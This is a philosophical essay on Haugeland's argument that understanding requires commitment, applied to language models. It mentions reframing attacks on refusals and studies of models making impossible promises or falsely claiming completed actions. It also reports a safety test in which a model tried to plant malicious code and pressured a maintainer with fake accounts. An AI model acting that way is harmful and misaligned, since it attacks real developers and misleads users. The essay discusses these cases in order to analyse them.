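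Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview from 2006, asked Haugeland what any of this had to do with responsibility. His answer amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. Nothing has original intentionality unless it can be right or wrong about things, in a way that depends on the things themselves.
2. It can be wrong in this way only if it puts its claims at risk, so that it could come across results that its own principles rule out.
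3. Such a conflict means nothing to someone who does not care about resolving it.
4. Caring about it includes being prepared, if all else fails, to give up the whole framework.
5. A computer cannot take responsibility like this, because it cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program.

If all five are true, a computer's words are about things only in the way that a shopping list is.

Haugeland's argument differs from the best-known argument against thinking machines, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following instructions written in English, without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland thought this was irrelevant, because the claim had been that the whole computer system might understand Chinese, not the part that follows the instructions. His own complaint is that nothing matters to the whole system.

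### Toddlers, dogs and antibodies

A daydream about a unicorn is neither right nor wrong, but it is still about a unicorn. Haugeland can reply that nobody could have such a daydream without being able to be right or wrong about ordinary horses. So his first premise is reasonable, but animals may already meet the condition it sets without putting a theory at risk. Toribio argued that a healthy bird is wrong about a butterfly when yellow turns out not to mean poison, and Millikan's hoverfly sometimes chases a distant bird.

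Haugeland's reason for demanding risk comes from science. Galle could have pointed his telescope at the predicted spot and found no planet there, whereas astrologers avoid claims that an observation could refute. A review of the book that contains Haugeland's chapter, *Computationalism* (2011), objects that scientists need their elaborate methods because people do not normally acquire knowledge that way. The reviewer gives the example of the immune system, in which a person's antibodies match the germs that have infected her. The match is no accident, but it results from biological selection rather than research. This example is not ideal, since an antibody fits a germ much as a key fits a lock, and we don't say that a key is true of its lock.

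A toddler who knows that her father is in the kitchen is a better example. Haugeland was convinced his argument also worked for common sense, "perhaps with more work and less clarity". But it is hard to say how much risk he should require. If the toddler takes enough risk by going to the kitchen and being surprised to find it empty, so does a dog that runs to the door at the sound of the wrong car. If she must compare what she finds with general principles, she probably knows nothing about her father until she is older. Haugeland thought that animals and robots have only an imitation of intentionality, so he needs a standard that the toddler meets and the dog does not.

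The premise about caring seems right for scientists, since someone who did not mind whether her theory fitted her observations would hardly be a scientist. The reviewer asks why engineers could not program a machine to criticise its own results, and to some extent they have. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, rejects any proof with a gap in it. Only the mathematicians who use Lean care about the gaps, so whatever detects a conflict need not be what cares about it. Similarly, a bored laboratory technician may measure samples accurately for his wages and never wonder what the measurements show. They are still about the samples, and they still count for or against a theory because someone else does wonder what they show.

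Haugeland came close to accepting this when he told Pagondiotis that original intentionality requires a readiness to give up a framework "at least sometimes and in some people". Le Verrier died in 1877 still believing in Vulcan, yet he certainly had thoughts about Mercury. But if a few responsible people can make everyone else's words meaningful, it is not obvious why only human beings should benefit. The clerk who rejects green ink can talk about planets because astronomers have taken responsibility for what they say about planets. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of human writing, uses the astronomers' words too. Haugeland would probably answer that the clerk *could* take responsibility, even if he never does, while the model could not. His whole case against computers then depends on the claim that they cannot refuse their programs.

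### The program a computer cannot refuse

Haugeland said that people can choose whether to follow a rule, but computers cannot. A secure operating system can block a lower-priority program, but the machine has to run whichever program has the highest priority. He thought that someone who disobeys an order out of conscience is deciding who she is. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that she is only obeying a higher-priority rule of her own.

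His picture suits the systems he spent most of his career criticising, which he named "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence". Their programmers wrote explicit rules, and the machine followed them. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. The software does arithmetic on billions of numbers adjusted by training. It cannot decline to do that arithmetic, but a person can refuse an order even though her nerve cells must obey the laws of chemistry. A model receives its orders as sentences in a conversation, and models do refuse some of them. If a landlord asks for a letter from an invented government office to scare his tenant into leaving, the model may well decline and explain that the letter would be a fraud.

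The model appears to have distinguished what it was told to do from what it ought to do, which is the ability that Haugeland thought machines lacked. A company trained it to refuse, but training does not rule out taking a stand, since everyone who can take one was trained by their upbringing. Thompson's teachers trained him with a strap, and he now gives the right answers in geometry because he sees that they are right. Whether the model's refusal is a stand or only a disposition depends on what its training produced.

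*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) draws on a 2025 criticism by the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training produces only "shallow alignment". This training reinforces habits such as refusing certain requests and repeating certain safety phrases, but it does not teach a model to reason about what to do when norms conflict. Attackers exploit this by creating conflicts between norms, such as honesty and avoiding harm.

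The landlord could try again and say that he needs the letter for a novel. If the model writes it with the tenant's real name and address, it was only responding to how the first request sounded when it refused. If it points out that a novel does not need a real address, it has understood what was wrong with the letter. That would be responsiveness to reasons, which Arpaly found in Huck. Haugeland also wants the model to hold *itself* to the standard, and one refusal could not show that about a person either. If a nurse refuses to falsify a chart, we learn more about her by seeing whether she also corrects an old entry of her own that nobody has questioned.

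This comparison is hard to make with a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh. Anna could hold it against herself that she had let the rook's illegal move pass. The chatbot can apologise for a mistake it made five minutes ago, but in the next conversation it has no record of the mistake and cannot hold it against itself. Developers can remove that obstacle by giving a model a memory of earlier conversations, but it would still be unclear whether the model treated an old mistake as its own or merely as information about what a chatbot once said.

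### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in the same tradition as Haugeland, thinks the change from written rules to trained networks was a great advance that leaves the main problem unsolved. An example Haugeland liked shows the advance. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that a machine could not translate "The box was in the pen" without working out that the pen is probably a playpen, since boxes do not fit inside fountain pens. But if the previous sentence is about missing microfilm, the box may be small enough to fit in a fountain pen. For a generation, programmers tried and failed to make machines find the relevant fact. Language models now handle such sentences routinely. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith explains that the old systems divided the world into neat categories that it does not have, whereas networks pick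 up huge numbers of weak correlations that no category captures.

Smith calls what these networks do "reckoning". They process representations, often superbly, but without any commitment to whether those representations match the world. "Judgment", in his sense, requires an ethical commitment to getting the world right and the ability to tell things apart from representations of them. Suppose a navigation system directs a driver over a bridge that collapsed last week. The driver sees the gap and stops trusting the map because, unlike the system, she cares whether the map matches the road.

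A car with cameras could also detect the gap and correct the map. Smith would have to say the car was only comparing one representation with another, but the driver arguably does the same with her eyesight and the map. So the difference between the driver and the car has to be that she cares. Smith's standard is also very demanding, as he admits. Much of what people do at work is reckoning, and Hobbes thought all reason was reckoning.

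People have also long lowered their opinion of an ability once machines acquire it. In the eighteenth century, great feats of mental arithmetic were a sign of genius, but they lost that status as calculation became mechanical. This history should make us suspicious of anyone who first claims in 2026 that real intelligence is whatever language models lack. The objection is weaker against Haugeland, because he was already saying that computers don't give a damn back when they could do very little, and he expected this to remain true however much they improved.

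Lemelin defends Haugeland on these terms. He accepts that people often can't tell a language model's writing from a person's, and says that recent progress should humble anyone who argues about what computers can never do. But he denies that the models understand what they write. He rejects what he calls additive views, on which human understanding is the processing a machine does plus something extra, such as a sense of self. He prefers a transformative view, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, on which caring changes the nature of everything else a thinker does. Haugeland had written that only a being that cares about who it is can read at all, which opposes the idea that people and language models both read in different ways, as birds and aeroplanes both fly in different ways.

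When a woman reads the word "malignant" in a letter from the hospital, she understands that her life may be about to change, rather than first working out the meaning and then adding fear. A secretary who files the letter also understands the word, even if he has never met her. Lemelin could say that he understands it because illness could disrupt his own life, which is plausible but difficult to test. Lemelin also cites models' indifference to the consequences of what they say, which have sometimes been gruesome. But if careless behaviour is evidence that a model does not understand, then consistently careful behaviour should be some evidence that it does.

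Other researchers look inside the models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether LLMs rely on superficial statistics or form internal structures sophisticated enough to compare with human understanding. Even such structures would not satisfy Haugeland, just as knowing the rules did not make Ben a committed chess player.

### What caring might be made of

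Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger’s Bots* (2023) agrees with Haugeland that computers do not give a damn but suggests that one day they might. People try to get things right because they can run out of food, time and luck, and will eventually die. A computer does not care where its electricity comes from. But no one designed human intelligence, which evolved from creatures that cared about nothing. Perhaps developers could produce responsible machines gradually, by selecting the better ones in each generation as farmers do with cattle.

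Breeders can select only for what they can detect, so a machine that behaved carefully because careful machines pass tests would be selected as readily as one that cared. But natural selection also acted on what creatures did, and it produced people who care.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, makes a more definite proposal, developing an idea that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett adopted late in his career, that a mind must consist of parts that themselves care in simpler ways. The abstract compares a company with a club of volunteers. A company that replaces an accountant goes on pursuing profit as before, but a club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because they are made up of what the members want. The company's goal is also easier to fake, since someone can falsify the figures, whereas convincing the club's members that things are going well would take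 a separate deception for each of them. The Go-playing program AlphaGo wants to win only in the thin way that a company wants profit, and the same may be true of language models. But the proposal does not rule out a machine with the right sort of parts.

This explains more about caring than Haugeland did, but it seems to be about a different kind of caring. A stray dog has a great deal at stake, because its living cells constantly work to keep themselves going, but Haugeland would still deny that it has original intentionality. Conversely, an old judge who no longer minds whether he lives or dies may be scrupulous about the evidence in his last case. Human beings may have needed something to lose in order to develop standards, but a creature can have something to lose without holding itself to any standards. Engineers who gave a machine a stake in its own survival might therefore get one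 that, like the dog, doesn't hold itself to standards.

### Finding where a commitment breaks

Fleig-Goldstein tries to define commitment without deciding what a system feels or believes. He agrees with critics of dispositional theories that a commitment is more than a disposition, or even a disposition to acquire a disposition. Someone may be disposed to become a person who scrolls through social media all day, yet not think that she ought to become one. A committed person accepts criticism when she falls short and tries to do better. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this readiness shows up in how a system copes when its circumstances change.

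To test for a commitment, an experimenter chooses a goal and changes the system's constraints, meaning any facts about it that limit how well it can pursue the goal. Examples are a person's hunger and a language model's input text. The experimenter then checks whether the system still does as well as its resources allow. A chess program that uses the best possible rule of thumb for looking five moves ahead fails the test if it keeps using that rule after getting enough computing power to look fifty moves ahead. A system that changes its strategy whenever its constraints change has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to the goal.

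He also uses it to compare commitments. Let B(x) be the set of constraints under which x stops doing as well as its resources allow. Then:

x is more strongly committed than y if B(x) ⊂ B(y)

A ⊂ B means that B contains everything in A and something more. Suppose Olga would eat meat only if she were starving on a desert island, while Peter would eat it in that situation and also whenever a restaurant had nothing else. Olga is more strongly committed to avoiding meat, because Peter's set of exceptions contains all of hers and one more. If Quentin would eat meat only to avoid offending his hosts, we cannot rank him against Olga, because neither of their sets contains the other.

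The account works best for explaining lapses. Suppose two people on the island both eat meat, but one believes it is wrong and the other believes the rule has an exception for survival. Training in self-control might help the first person resist, but it would make no difference to the second, who was not failing at anything. A defender of dispositions had trouble explaining how Anna let herself down when she allowed the rook's illegal move. Fleig-Goldstein can say that she fell short of something she would have achieved if she had been less tired.

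But an addict who hates his addiction may be resourceful. When his money runs out he borrows, and when the police arrest his dealer he finds another. He seems to pass the test for being committed to heroin, although he does not think he ought to take it. Cases like his were the reason for saying that dispositions are not commitments, so meta-reflection does not seem sufficient for commitment.

The test also has trouble with the readiness to give something up. An astronomer who was still hunting for Vulcan in 1930, with ever more ingenious methods, would do better at the goal of finding Vulcan than a colleague who had given up the search. If the experimenter chose the goal of explaining Mercury's orbit, the colleague would do better. Because the experimenter chooses the goal, the test cannot show which goal an astronomer *should* pursue, and for Haugeland the astronomer's responsibility is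 largely to decide that.

The test is more useful for refusals, because it replaces a yes-or-no question with one researchers can investigate. They could translate the landlord's request into Welsh, put it into a story or bury it in a long conversation, and record which changes make the model comply. If the model still refused in every case, its refusal would at least not be shallow.

### "I'll remind you tomorrow"

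Asserting and promising are the most familiar ways people make themselves answerable by speaking, and language models produce the words for both. Someone who asserts something presents herself as being in a position to know it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training models on people's ratings of their answers teaches the models to assert things without justification. It gives the example of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar.

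Perhaps models are not really asserting anything. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) contrasts asserting with reading aloud, which requires only that the speaker say what is on the page, whether or not she believes it. An actress who reads out a false line has not lied. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the suggestion that models make "quasi-assertions", which lack the beliefs and intentions behind ordinary assertions but may inform people just as well. That seems right. Passengers can learn their new gate from an airport loudspeaker whether the voice belongs to an employee or a computer. But if the gate is wrong, they will complain to the airline, so a computer can pass on knowledge while someone else is responsible for what it says.

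A promise is harder to separate from whoever is responsible for keeping it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's view that language systems can appropriately state facts but should not make promises. Language systems make promises anyway, and in *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied those that nothing in a system's tools or software could carry out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it may say it will remind her tomorrow morning to pay the rent, although it has no way to do so.

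Four fairly small models received 293 requests of this kind. When they had no tools and no information about how they ran, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed, either by promising the impossible or by claiming they had done something they had not. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed only 4.4 per cent of the time. It avoided failure mainly by saying that it could not help or by asking a question.

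The small models' failures are more simply explained by supposing that they do not know what happens to them after they reply than that they do not know what a promise is. They learned to write from people, who are normally still around the next day. When the researchers told the models how they ran, failures fell by nearly half in cases where the request was impossible. But this explanation does not cover every failure, because the extra information made no difference in some versions of the chatbot that had a tool for setting reminders. Every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised a reminder and did not set one. People do the same when they say they will call back and forget to make a note of it.

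A model that set every reminder would not show that it was committed, since alarm clocks also remind people reliably. On Hart's view, a promise gives the other person authority over what the promiser does. The user can cancel her reminder, but if it never came, it is much less clear that she could hold that against the model, beyond deciding not to use it again.

### A proof, a first draft and an attack

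Suppose a language model finds a proof that mathematicians have wanted for a century and writes it in a million lines of Lean, which a computer then checks.

Haugeland's argument is compatible with the model doing great intellectual work without being committed to anything, unlike the view that such work requires commitment from whoever does it. In mathematics, as in chess, there is a mechanical way to tell whether a step is legal. Lean would reject a faulty step whether or not the model cared about it, and the mathematicians who wanted the proof would care about the result. No anomaly like Mercury's orbit would make it necessary to ask whether the standards of proof were the right ones.

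Such a proof would still cast doubt on the idea that a machine's words get all their meaning from people. Someone reading ten lines a minute without stopping would need more than two months to read a million, so the proof might be correct even if nobody had read most of it. Haugeland could say that the lines are about numbers because people wrote the definitions they depend on, and that a pocket calculator also displays sums nobody has done before. But a calculator follows a procedure that its designers already understood, while a model might reach its proof by a method that was new to everyone.

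Most research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, so nothing would stop a model from handing in a careless first draft. A follower of Haugeland might say that such a model did not care enough to check its work.

But human researchers also stop at the first draft and overrate their own work, which is one reason they have colleagues check it. And a lack of commitment cannot explain why some models are more careful than others. GPT-6.1 Sol failed far less often than the small models that Tang and colleagues tested. If none of these models is committed to anything, the difference must have another cause, probably their size and training.

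Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran a safety test in which it gave models internet access, switched off their filters against cyber misuse and reviewed 122 runs. In the worst case, which went beyond carelessness, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm and said the test did not reflect how companies use the model.

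A person who did this might be breaking a standard she accepted, or might have no such standard. The attack alone does not show which is true of the model. Brandom thinks a judger has to reconcile her commitments with each other. A model that called such attacks harmful when asked, but carried them out anyway, would have failed to do this. Its disapproval might then be only a learned habit of answering questions about attacks.

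What a model believes about its surroundings also matters. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. A model that attacks real software because it believes the software is simulated has made a mistake about its surroundings, which is different from not caring whom it harms.

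People also do things they say they would never do. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In his first published study, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. When he described the experiment to other people and asked what they would do, all of them said they would stop. Nobody concludes from this that the volunteers were incapable of commitment. Many of them trembled, sweated and argued with the experimenter as they continued, which suggests that they were violating a standard they accepted. If a model protested while it attacked someone, the protest would be weaker evidence that it accepted a standard, because models are trained on a great deal of text about how people protest.

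### Solving, meaning and answering

If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, Haugeland gave no good reason to think it requires commitment from the solver. Someone may have to care which problems are worth solving and whether the solutions are right, but it doesn't have to be the solver.

If intelligence includes meaning something by what one says, whether it needs commitment depends on what gives words their meaning, and none of the evidence about AI systems settles that. Millikan thought a rat could acquire new purposes by learning. If training can similarly give a language model purposes, its words might be about things without any commitment, its own or anyone else's. If Haugeland is right that meaning depends on responsible people, a model might still share in it as the clerk does. To exclude the model, Haugeland would need to show that it could never take responsibility, and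 his point about highest-priority programs does not show this.

Intelligence might also mean being answerable for one's own standards. In this sense it requires commitment, but only because answering for a standard is most of what Haugeland meant by commitment. He believed that this capacity was the essence of being human, but one can agree that it is important without thinking that everything else we call intelligence depends on it. No current AI system has clearly shown this capacity. If the hospital's chatbot stopped replying at three in the morning, the mother would complain to the hospital, and an apology from the chatbot would not satisfy her.
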